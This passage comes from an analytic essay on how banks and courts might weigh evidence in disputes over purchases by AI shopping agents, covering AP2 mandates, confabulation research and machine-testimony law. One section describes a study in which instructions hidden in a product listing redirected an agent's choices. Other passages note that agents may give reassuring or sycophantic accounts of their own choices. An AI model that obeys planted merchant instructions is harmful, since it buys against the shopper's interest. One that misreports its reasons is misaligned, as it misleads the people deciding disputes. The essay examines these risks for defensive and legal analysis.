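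The argument holds only if whoever decides the dispute knows roughly how reliable each kind of record is and has time to use that knowledge. An issuer spends very little on each dispute and may lack both the knowledge and the time. Letting issuers weigh evidence freely would also be a change for card disputes, where the reason code determines what evidence counts. PayPal tells sellers that what matters most is whether a transaction followed the expected rules of authorisation and fulfilment, so an agent's reasons would add little.

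### People misreport their reasons too

People who decide disputes listen to human shoppers' explanations, even though shoppers often don't know why they chose a product. Supporters therefore also argue that an agent's explanation shouldn't be dismissed just because it may not give the real reason for the agent's choice.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two studies, run in shops and presented as consumer surveys, in which passers-by were asked which of several garments was the best quality and why. One study used four different nightgowns and 378 people. The other used four identical pairs of nylon stockings and 52 people. In both, people favoured the right-most item, and they preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone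 denied that it had mattered.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name products such as a detergent. The eight word pairs used as cues doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, students almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

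Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one. If the agent had bought the product because of its sponsored position, "It was the best rated" would be a plausible explanation but the wrong one.

These studies do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because the researchers looked for situations in which they expected errors. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. This distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't help much in a dispute, where the person judging it wants to know what caused the decision.

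Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, caught people giving reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including suspicions reported later, the figure was no more than 26%.

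Most participants then justified choosing a face they had actually rejected, and some cited features that only the substituted face had. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A decider therefore can't rely on a confident tone to identify a true account. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) examines the same problem in eyewitness identification, where a mistaken account can do far more harm than in a consumer dispute.

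Drawing on research of this kind, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. On that view, a bank that accepts a shopper's account of what they meant to buy has no good reason to refuse even to read the agent's account.

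### Where the comparison with a human witness weakens

Courts hear unreliable witnesses partly because they have ways to test and discipline them, so human error alone does not make an agent's account equal to a person's as evidence.

A lawyer can cross-examine a shopper about what they remember. An agent can answer questions too, but its answers are newly generated text, and the provider may have replaced the model since the purchase. This difference matters a good deal in court but less in a chargeback, where the banks work from documents and nobody cross-examines the shopper either.

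A model has no money or liberty to lose, unlike a shopper, who risks prosecution or the loss of their bank account for lying to the bank. The nearest substitute is to penalise the agent provider, for example by removing it from Visa's programme. That gives the provider a reason to build a system that reports accurately, but it doesn't make the model's explanation equivalent to testimony under oath.

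The shopper also has an obvious stake in the refund, and people who decide disputes know to allow for it. An agent has no such stake of its own, but its provider does and may prefer explanations that reassure customers or protect the company. Someone who doesn't know how the provider trained and instructed the model can't tell in which direction to correct for that bias.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives a broader reason for treating machines more strictly. Hill argues that hidden human thought processes are fairly stable and similar across people, while AI systems vary widely and change quickly. Much of the argument concerns catastrophic or discriminatory decisions, which a headphones order does not involve. But familiarity still matters in a dispute, because an experienced analyst has heard thousands of customers explain themselves and may never have seen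 an explanation from a model released last month.

These differences are good reasons to give an agent's account less weight than a comparable human one, but weaker reasons to refuse to consider it, especially when it can be checked against a log.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, used a chatbot's statements against the airline that ran it. The tribunal's governing statute lets it accept relevant information whether or not a court would admit it, which is close to the freedom supporters want for weighing agents' logs and explanations.

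Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the airline's policy page, which the chatbot's answer linked to, customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt produced a screenshot of the chat.

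Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It decided the case on the documents, without an oral hearing, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way before taxes and charges.

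Moffatt used the screenshot to prove that the chatbot had made a promise, and won because the promise was misleading. Nobody asked the chatbot why it had made the promise or relied on its account of how it worked. The closest parallel in the headphones case is a message from the agent telling the shopper that the pair is returnable. The statement "It was the best rated" differs because it is useful as an explanation only if it is true.

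The decision also has limited authority. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a "low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially.

Moffatt v. Air Canada illustrates why it matters whether a statement helps or hurts the party that controls the system producing it. Air Canada ran the chatbot, could have corrected it and had no interest in having it promise refunds that the airline would refuse, so it could hardly dismiss the screenshot as self-serving. If Air Canada had instead relied on a chatbot message saying "I explained the policy correctly", its evidence would have come from a system it controlled, and Moffatt would have had little means of testing it. Lawyers make a related distinction between a party's admissions and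 hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts.

The same reasoning applies to an agent provider. If the agent says "I checked the return policy," that statement deserves little weight in the provider's favour unless the log records the visit. An admission such as "I missed the return condition" deserves more weight when the shopper uses it against the provider. But a model may agree with an angry customer who asks, "You ignored what I told you, didn't you?", so the decider should see the question as well as the answer.

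The agent provider is usually not a party to a chargeback, so the agent's admission would be used against a merchant that did not build the agent or control what it wrote. *Moffatt* does not help the shopper in that situation. The case would be much more relevant if the store ran the agent itself, as Amazon does with its shopping assistant Rufus, which Pinsent Masons reports has a "Buy For Me" function. A store whose own assistant described final-sale headphones as returnable would be in nearly the same position as Air Canada.

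## The case for counting only signed records of what the buyer approved

A bank that counts an agent's explanation as evidence has to decide how much to believe it. To avoid that problem, engineers who design payment protocols for agents want the shopper to sign a record of what the agent may buy, in terms that ordinary software can check. The outcome of a dispute would then depend on whether the purchase fits the record. On the strict version of this view, the agent's explanation doesn't count as evidence for either side.

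The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, develops this idea in detail. Under one of its principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", trust in an agent cannot rest only on interpreting a language model's "ambiguous, probabilistic outputs". *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (Huang and Huang, 2025) similarly describes mandates as a way to establish trust without relying solely on a model's inferences. Both wordings leave some room for a model's outputs, and AP2 does not forbid banks to read an agent's explanation, so the strict view goes further than the protocol it draws on.

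The main argument for counting only signed records is cost. Issuers can pay for very little staff time on each dispute, while software can compare two numbers for almost nothing and get the same answer every time. The strict rule also gives agent providers no reward for training a model to write persuasive explanations.

Kaushik, technology chief of the FIDO Alliance (an industry body best known for passkey standards), lists three things that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need to know: what the user authorised, what the agent had permission to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. The list does not include the agent's reason for choosing a product.

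### How AP2 turns a request into signed records

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and builds the order, and the merchant sells the product. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the shopper the terms and collects their approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from running that screen and requires every check to run in conventional code. One company may fill several or all of these roles.

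The shopper's approval consists of two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the shopper is buying, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. The credential provider, the payment processor and, if involved, the card network check this mandate.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps for a shopper who is present to approve the order:

1. The agent assembles a basket with the merchant, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
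2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the shopper the contents, checks their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates. Each mandate includes a hash of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can later attach the payment to a different order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
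5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with its current basket and starts the payment.
6. The merchant signs a checkout receipt, and the payment processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt gives the time and the outcome, and contains a hash of the mandate it answers.

AP2 calls these mandates closed because they cover one finished order. A shopper who wants the agent to buy later on its own instead signs open mandates, which set conditions for the purchase. The agent must first repeat back its interpretation of the shopper's request. The trusted surface then writes the agent's public key into the open mandates so no other program can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, and its published example allows one hour.

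When the agent has built an order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant's software checks the order against the shopper's conditions, and the credential provider does the same for the payment. If either cannot tell whether the order meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the shopper back to approve the final order.

A record "signed by the user" may have been signed with a key that belongs to the agent provider, if the other parties have agreed to trust that provider. Such a signature shows that the provider vouches for the shopper's approval, which is weaker evidence when the shopper blames the provider's own agent. The agent's signature on the closed mandates is also limited evidence. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a draft internet standard, points out that possession of a key shows that "some party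 controls a secret", not that a program behaved as its owner authorised.

### What a bank can do with the mandates in a dispute

Under the specification, whoever examines a dispute repeats the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate, recomputes the hash of the merchant's checkout, confirms that the payment mandate refers to the same order, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If all the checks pass, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties each saw.

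AP2 leaves the rest to others, including how to decide the dispute, how long to keep the records and how to retrieve them. These gaps affect the issuer most. The payment mandate can reach the card network, but it contains only the payment details and a hash that identifies the order. The items and return terms are in the checkout mandate, which is expected to come from the agent or the merchant. The specification describes automatic retrieval of that mandate as a substantial benefit but does not define a way to do it. A bank investigating the headphones purchase might therefore see a valid $189 payment and have to ask the merchant for everything else.

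### The headphones with a field for returns, and without one

Suppose the shopper signed open mandates and left the agent to buy the headphones on its own. The price is easy to check, since the payment mandate sets a maximum of $200 and the order came to $189.

Returns are harder to settle from signed records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine includes refundability among the terms that AP2 covers, but AP2's *Checkout Mandate* for version 0.2 defines conditions only for which merchants the agent may use and which products, listed by identifier, it may buy. In the published example, the agent buys sneakers for $199. The merchant's signed checkout includes "30-day returns" as plain text, but no condition refers to it.

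Other parties can add conditions to AP2 if each has a unique name, a defined format and a rule for evaluating it. Suppose the industry has added a condition called "returnable", and merchants fill in a matching field in the checkouts they sign.

| Term | What the shopper signed | What the merchant signed | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Maximum $200 | $189 | Within the limit |
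| Returns, as a field | Returnable: yes | Returnable: no | Breaks the condition |
| Returns, as free text | Nothing, because the request is only in the chat | A line reading "final sale" | No fields to compare |

With the field in place, the merchant's software should have refused the order, and the shopper would have had no charge to dispute. If the merchant took the order anyway, the bank can compare the two values and see that the merchant skipped a check that AP2 requires. If the merchant had signed "returnable: yes" and then refused to take the headphones back, the refusal would be inconsistent with the record it signed. The agent's statement that the pair was the best rated might be true, but it would not affect either dispute.

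Without the field, every signature is valid and the order passes every required check. A bank analyst with access to the chat would see that "returnable" conflicts with "final sale", but couldn't tell from the mandates who should have caught the conflict. The merchant ran every required check, while the agent may have missed the notice on the page or dropped the condition when it drafted the mandates. Many real conflicts are less obvious. If the shopper asked for headphones that were "easy to return" and the merchant charges $25 for restocking, somebody has to interpret the request, which the signed record was meant to make unnecessary.

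A shopper who is present at checkout can lose a dispute even when the record includes a field for returnability. If the trusted surface showed "returnable: no" and the shopper approved the order, the closed mandate is strong evidence for the merchant because it records consent to a final sale, whatever the shopper told the agent earlier. Any remaining complaint is against the agent provider, which the chargeback process does not cover.

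### Why a monthly limit needs a running total

Some conditions fit into a field but cannot be checked from a single order. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Say the agent spends $70, $85 and $80 at three shops, then $90 at a fourth. Every payment is far below $300, and no merchant has done anything wrong. Only someone who knows about the earlier purchases can tell that the last one brings the month's total to $325.

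AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget condition. The checker adds the new payment to all earlier ones under the same mandate and approves it only if the sum is within the limit. This works when one party, such as a single wallet, has a record of every payment. If the agent spreads its purchases over two wallets, each may have a record of only part of the total.

Refunds complicate the sum further. If the shopper had returned $30 of food from the second shop before the fourth purchase, net spending would be $295, and the merchant could argue that the agent never exceeded the limit. AP2's budget rule adds each approved payment to the total but has no step for subtracting refunds.

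Better signatures cannot solve this, because the shopper signed the limit before any spending took place. In September 2026, EMVCo (2026), which the major card networks own, released a draft framework that proposes a shared layer called Intent Services. Banks, merchants and others could use it to register a consumer's instructions, then look them up and manage them before, during and after a purchase. The draft focuses on recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and events after a sale. In a dispute over the $90 of groceries, the issuer could look up how much of the budget was left at the time of purchase instead of collecting records from four shops.

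The same service could show whether permission was still in force. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep ordering dog food for up to $80 a month, and might later change or revoke that instruction. A January mandate that hasn't expired still carries a valid signature in March, even if the customer cancelled in February, so the bank needs some other record to learn of the cancellation.

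A shared record would weaken privacy by collecting people's shopping instructions in one or a few places. Under AP2, by contrast, the agent reveals only the conditions that a particular order requires. EMVCo's draft limits retrieval to authorised parties, but more parties will need access if the service is to settle more disputes.

### How the other schemes compare, and where each one stands

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is the scheme closest to AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, after a biometric check it combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The Paypers reports that each party sees only the part it needs, for example to investigate fraud or resolve a dispute. According to Kaushik, AP2 standardises how people define and communicate permission, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others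 verify it as evidence. Issuers and merchants could then check the permission without relying on "proprietary logs or opaque systems". However, if the consumer's instructions are incomplete, the record will be too.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with identity. *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent signs the request it sends to a merchant's website. The merchant uses the agent's public key to confirm who sent the request and that nobody altered it. The protocol also describes signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment. The protocol would help a merchant rebut the claim that a malicious bot ordered the headphones, but an approved agent can still buy the wrong pair.

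| Scheme | Main question it answers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Does this order fit what the shopper approved? | Version 0.2, with standards work continuing at the FIDO Alliance |
| Verifiable Intent | Can the parties prove what the shopper approved? | Open-source specification, also under development at the FIDO Alliance |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Did a Visa-approved agent send this request? | Specification and sample code available to merchants |
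| Intent Services | What permission and budget remain now? | Draft, with public comments closed on 30 September |

AP2 moved to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 to keep the protocol independent of any one platform, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance assigned it to a payments working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa. That group will evaluate and develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, so the finished standard may differ from either.

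Few disputes can have tested these records yet. Lumar's protocol tracker listed early pilots of AP2 in July 2026 but no verified production use by a third party. Intent Services is optional, and Visa's public dispute guides still have no field for a mandate. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to make their schemes work together. Until they succeed, an issuer may have to read several formats.

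Version 0.2 also has inconsistencies that matter because the system relies on exact comparison. AP2 records payments in cents, so a $70 purchase appears as 7000, but its sample budget gives $1,000 as 1000.00. Software that compared the two without converting them would reject the first grocery order under a $300 budget. According to the documentation for UCP, a companion protocol for online shopping, AP2's rules on how merchants may sign are also inconsistent. The working group can easily fix these problems, but a bank should not yet treat a failed check as proof of wrongdoing.

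### Wishes that do not fit into fields

People often want things that no merchant lists as a field, such as a quiet hotel. In AP2's example, an agent is told to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 limit goes straight into the payment mandate, but "close to the main stage" first has to be translated into specific terms, perhaps a list of acceptable seating blocks.

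To deal with vague requests, AP2 has the agent repeat the task back in more exact terms for the shopper to approve, and a merchant that is still unsure can call the shopper back before selling. "Quiet hotel" might become "a room facing the courtyard, with a guest rating for noise of at least 8 out of 10". If the room meets those terms but is still noisy, the shopper has no claim based on the mandate. A supporter of the strict view can accept that result because chargebacks have never covered disappointing choices, and a person who booked the same room by hand after reading the same ratings would have no claim either.

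That reply holds as long as the shopper understood the translation. But the agent does the translating. AP2 has the agent assemble the mandates after determining what the user wants, and doesn't specify how the agent should determine this. A language model's interpretation therefore goes into the record before anyone signs it, although under the protocol's own principle such an interpretation is an inadequate basis for trust.

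Suppose the agent in the headphones example drops "returnable" while drafting the instruction. The trusted surface then correctly displays a $200 limit and a few suitable products, but people find a missing line harder to notice than a wrong one. The shopper signs a technically valid record of the wrong instruction, and a rule that admits only signed fields would exclude the chat message that proves the mistake.

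One remedy would be to store the shopper's original words in the signed record, next to the fields. A bank could then compare the two without consulting the agent or its rationale. Somebody would still have to read and interpret the request, so this would save less work than checking the fields alone. A complete action log could also supply the shopper's words.

### Hidden instructions that act before anyone signs

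Prompt injection by a dishonest seller is a more serious problem because the party at fault stands to gain. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing such attacks is infeasible, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on an earlier version of AP2, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an unexpected product first in ten trials. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten. In six of those trials the ranking clearly contradicted what the shopper had asked for, but the mandates remained valid in every trial.

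The test was small, with one request, one older model and attacks written by hand. The shopper was also present and could still have rejected the basket. The results therefore can't show how often current agents would buy the wrong thing. But a few cases are enough to show that a valid mandate can follow from a corrupted choice. This can happen because the signature protects the order only from the moment of signing.

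AP2 responds that the shopper's conditions limit the damage. A manipulated agent can't spend more than $200 or, if the shopper set a list of approved merchants, pay anyone outside it. These limits protect against an emptied account but do much less for ordinary consumer disputes, which tend to involve small sums. The $189 headphones, for example, fall within the shopper's limit.

A manipulated agent might also try to use one open mandate for several orders. AP2 assigns the main duty to prevent this to the shopping agent's language-model component, which is the part an attacker can manipulate. Wallets, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

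Counting only signed mandates works worst when a merchant has planted hidden instructions for the shopper's agent. The merchant could answer the chargeback with a valid mandate, and the shopper would lose to the party that cheated. Supporters could allow an exception for fraud, but the proof would be the text the agent read, which is in the action log or on the merchant's page, not in anything the shopper signed.

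### Approval without reading

All of these replies depend on the shopper reading the screen before approving. AP2 describes the trusted surface as one that other parties trust to obtain informed consent, and verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw. A fingerprint and a matching hash can establish what the shopper approved and, if the screen worked properly, what it displayed, but not that the shopper read and understood it.

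Shoppers seem to want a say at this stage. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Yet people use agents to save attention, and someone who approves several baskets a week will probably check later ones less carefully than the first.

Supporters can point out that the law generally holds adults to the terms they sign, whether or not they read them, and that any record of consent would be weak evidence otherwise. That rule is reasonable for a screen with three lines on it, but harder to defend for a standing grocery mandate with a dozen merchants and a long list of acceptable substitutes.

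A trusted surface could reduce the problem by asking for separate approval of any term that departs from the shopper's request or is unusually harsh, such as a final sale. A shopper who had pressed a button marked "no returns" would find it very hard to dispute the headphones later, whereas a single fingerprint for the whole basket leaves room for doubt. The extra prompts would have to be rare, because shoppers who see one at every purchase will learn to approve those without reading them too.

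## The case for testing machine statements before believing them

The record of a shopper's approval shows only what they approved, even if they read every line first. When that record doesn't settle the dispute, someone will want to use the agent's statements, such as "It was the best rated". Evidence scholars and a US committee of judges and lawyers have considered requiring anyone who relies on a machine's statement to show first that the machine is reliable on that kind of question. This would be a middle course between accepting such statements and ignoring them.

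Testing a machine's statement requires more than proof that the record is genuine, which only shows that the record is what somebody says it is. An agent provider may be able to prove beyond doubt that its agent wrote "It was the best rated" at 3.15 pm on 2 December, but the sentence may still be false.

### Machines as sources that can be wrong

*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017), a *Yale Law Journal* article, makes the main scholarly case for testing machine statements before believing them. Courts worry that a human witness may lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive. Roth argues that machines have their own versions of these weaknesses, called "black box dangers". A machine can produce falsehoods because of its programming, give ambiguous output or analyse an event wrongly.

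All three could affect the headphones explanation. If a provider trains its agent to reassure customers, the agent may offer a comforting reason whatever happened. "Best rated" could mean the best in the shop or the best of six results on the first page. The agent may also have misjudged the ratings, for instance by ranking 4.8 stars from 11 reviews above 4.7 stars from 9,000.

Some machine records don't require the reader to trust the machine's judgment. If a log contains the shopper's typed request, the reader only has to trust that the software stored the words correctly. The screenshot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was this kind of evidence, because it only had to prove what the chatbot had promised.

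For machines whose credibility does matter, Roth proposes testing them before use, giving the opposing side access to them, and disclosing their earlier statements. Access would let an opponent change the inputs and see what happened, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Disclosure would matter a great deal with a language model, because a provider could ask its model ten times why it chose the headphones and submit only the answer that best supports its case. The shopper should therefore receive the other nine answers too.

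Requiring a human witness would not always help. Roth warns that experts sometimes just repeat a machine's output, which makes it look as if somebody has examined it. An employee of the provider who reads out the agent's explanation adds nothing unless they know how the system produced it.

Roth nevertheless opposes a general rule against risky machine evidence. Courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are unreliable, and a ban would exclude useful evidence along with the bad. On this view, banks and courts should consider more than signed mandates, but they should test a machine's explanation before accepting it.

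### Why US courts do not treat machine output as hearsay

The hearsay rule is the usual obstacle to relying on a statement made outside court. US federal rules define such a statement as one made by a person, and appeals courts have read "person" literally.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), technicians tested a driver's blood with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. Its computer printed data indicating alcohol and the drug PCP. The laboratory's director interpreted the printout at trial, but the technicians did not testify. The appeals court held that the data were statements of the machine, not of the technicians, and that a machine's statements cannot be hearsay.

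In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man said that officers had arrested him in Mexico, not the United States. Roth recounts that an officer had entered satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which marked a spot north of the border with a digital tack. The court accepted that a tack placed by hand would be "classic hearsay". But the program had placed this one, so the court left any doubts about accuracy to the rules on proving a record genuine.

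Both machines measured or located something outside themselves. An agent's explanation of its own choice is much more like a witness's statement, so a court could decide that these cases don't cover it. But that may be optimistic, because the US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The rule's remedy is cross-examination, which an AI process cannot undergo.

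The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his abstract, which gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. No evidence rule squarely prevents that testimony, or similar testimony from a merchant's employee that the shopper's AI agent admitted seeing the final-sale notice.

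Bellin's proposal would apply both the hearsay rule and its exceptions to machine statements. Under existing law, a statement by a party's employee or agent about their work is generally admissible against that party. If courts treated software the same way, the shopper could use the AI agent's admissions against its provider, but the provider could not use the AI agent's favourable statements in its own defence. The shopper would not need to hire an expert to get this result. Someone would still have to check that the shopper's question had not prompted the admission.

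### What a certificate can prove

A party that gets past the hearsay rule still has to authenticate the record. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. For computer output, Rule 901(b)(9) allows the party to do this by describing the process that produced the output and showing that it produces an accurate result.

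Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to supply this proof in a written certificate, without coming to court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. For a copy, the certificate often includes a statement that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side receives notice and can challenge either kind of certificate.

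These rules suit an action log. An engineer at the agent provider could certify that the software records each tool call with its time and result, and that the exported copy matches the stored file. The shopper might dispute the certificate by showing, for example, that the log omits a page the agent must have opened.

For a reasoning trace, "an accurate result" could mean that the software stored the model's text correctly, or that the text correctly explains why the model chose the headphones. An engineer can honestly certify the storage but may know nothing about whether the explanation is correct. Furman reports that the committee takes the same view of Rule 902(13). According to the rule's official note, a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable."

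### Routine records and records made for a dispute

Courts also distinguish records that a business makes routinely from those it makes because a dispute has begun. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), the business-records exception, allows a record into evidence despite being hearsay if somebody with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event and the business regularly made and kept such records. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way the business prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

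In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court limited the use of business records as evidence. The case arose from a collision between a train and a car at a level crossing. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railroad official and a state representative. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record. The Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit it because such statements, even if railroads routinely took them, were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading".

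An action log is much more like a railroad's timetable records than the engineer's statement. Software writes the log during every purchase, before anyone knows whether the shopper will complain. A reasoning trace has the same advantage if the provider keeps traces for all purchases, but a weaker one if the provider saves only those it expects to help.

An explanation that the agent gives after the shopper complains resembles the engineer's statement. Somebody asked for it because of the dispute, and by then the provider may have an interest in the answer. The model may also have information, including the complaint, that it did not have when it chose the headphones.

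Yet under the law on machine output, courts could admit this explanation more easily than the engineer's. The business-records exception matters only when a record is hearsay. If an agent's answer is not hearsay, the provider doesn't need the exception, and *Palmer* does not bar the answer. A court might therefore exclude a manager's report on the purchase but admit an account that the provider's model wrote the same afternoon. The judge would still have discretion to exclude the model's account as misleading.

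| Record | Is it hearsay in US courts? | What can a certificate prove? | What still needs testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Usually not, because the approval itself has legal effect | The system recorded this approval, and the copy is unchanged | Whether the approval screen showed the terms correctly |
| Action log | Not the events that software records, though it may contain hearsay written by people | The logging system works, and the copy is unchanged | Whether the system captures every relevant event |
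| Reasoning trace | Probably not | The model wrote this text before the purchase | Whether the text reports what led to the choice |
| After-the-fact explanation | Probably not | The model gave this answer to this question | Whether the answer is true, and how far the question or later information shaped it |

### Proposed Rule 707

The advisory committee tried to address part of this problem with a new rule. It already had a model in Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to help whoever decides the case, rest on enough facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied. An expert who relies on AI has to satisfy that rule, but someone who just runs the AI and presents its output may not have to.

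The committee proposed Rule 707, "Machine-Generated Evidence", in May 2025. The text reproduced by Bexis (2025), a blogger on product liability law, covered machine-generated evidence that was offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. The court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The version released for comment exempted simple scientific instruments.

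The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline, according to the minutes attached to Furman. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports more than 70 comments in all and testimony at two hearings.

Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

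Many critics objected to the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, pointed out in its formal comment that the term literally covers a computer printout (WLF, 2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a similar objection from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. The American Bar Association thought the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

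Others doubted there was a problem to solve. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law in January 2026 for attempts to offer generative AI conclusions without an expert and found none. The Department of Justice wanted no rule and thought judges could manage with their existing powers. But small consumer claims seldom produce a published decision, so published cases are a poor guide to them.

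Some critics feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied in a letter that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). But the critics had identified a real difficulty that arises after a judge admits the evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, raised it again in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asking whether anybody can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

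In May 2026, the committee settled on a revised draft for further study. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, the court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

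The draft's accompanying note would help anyone assessing an agent, even outside court. It lists factors for judges to consider: whether testers validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result, unless studies show a low error rate.

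The committee did not release the revised draft for comment. It decided to consult AI experts and trial lawyers at a conference in the autumn, and in June the committee above it also declined to act. By then, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their AI evidence project. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, by contrast, has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence, and the text is expected in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

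Even if Rule 707 took effect, it might not cover the agent's explanation for the headphones purchase. A human personal shopper who testified "I chose that pair because it had the best rating" would be describing their own reasons, not giving an expert opinion. Rule 702 would not apply to that testimony, so Rule 707 would not apply to the same statement from an agent. A statement that the pair was the best value among 40 models, based on an analysis of prices and reviews, looks much more like expert evidence. Under the draft rule, courts could therefore test the agent's analysis of the market more strictly than its explanation of its own choice, even though the explanation is probably harder to check.

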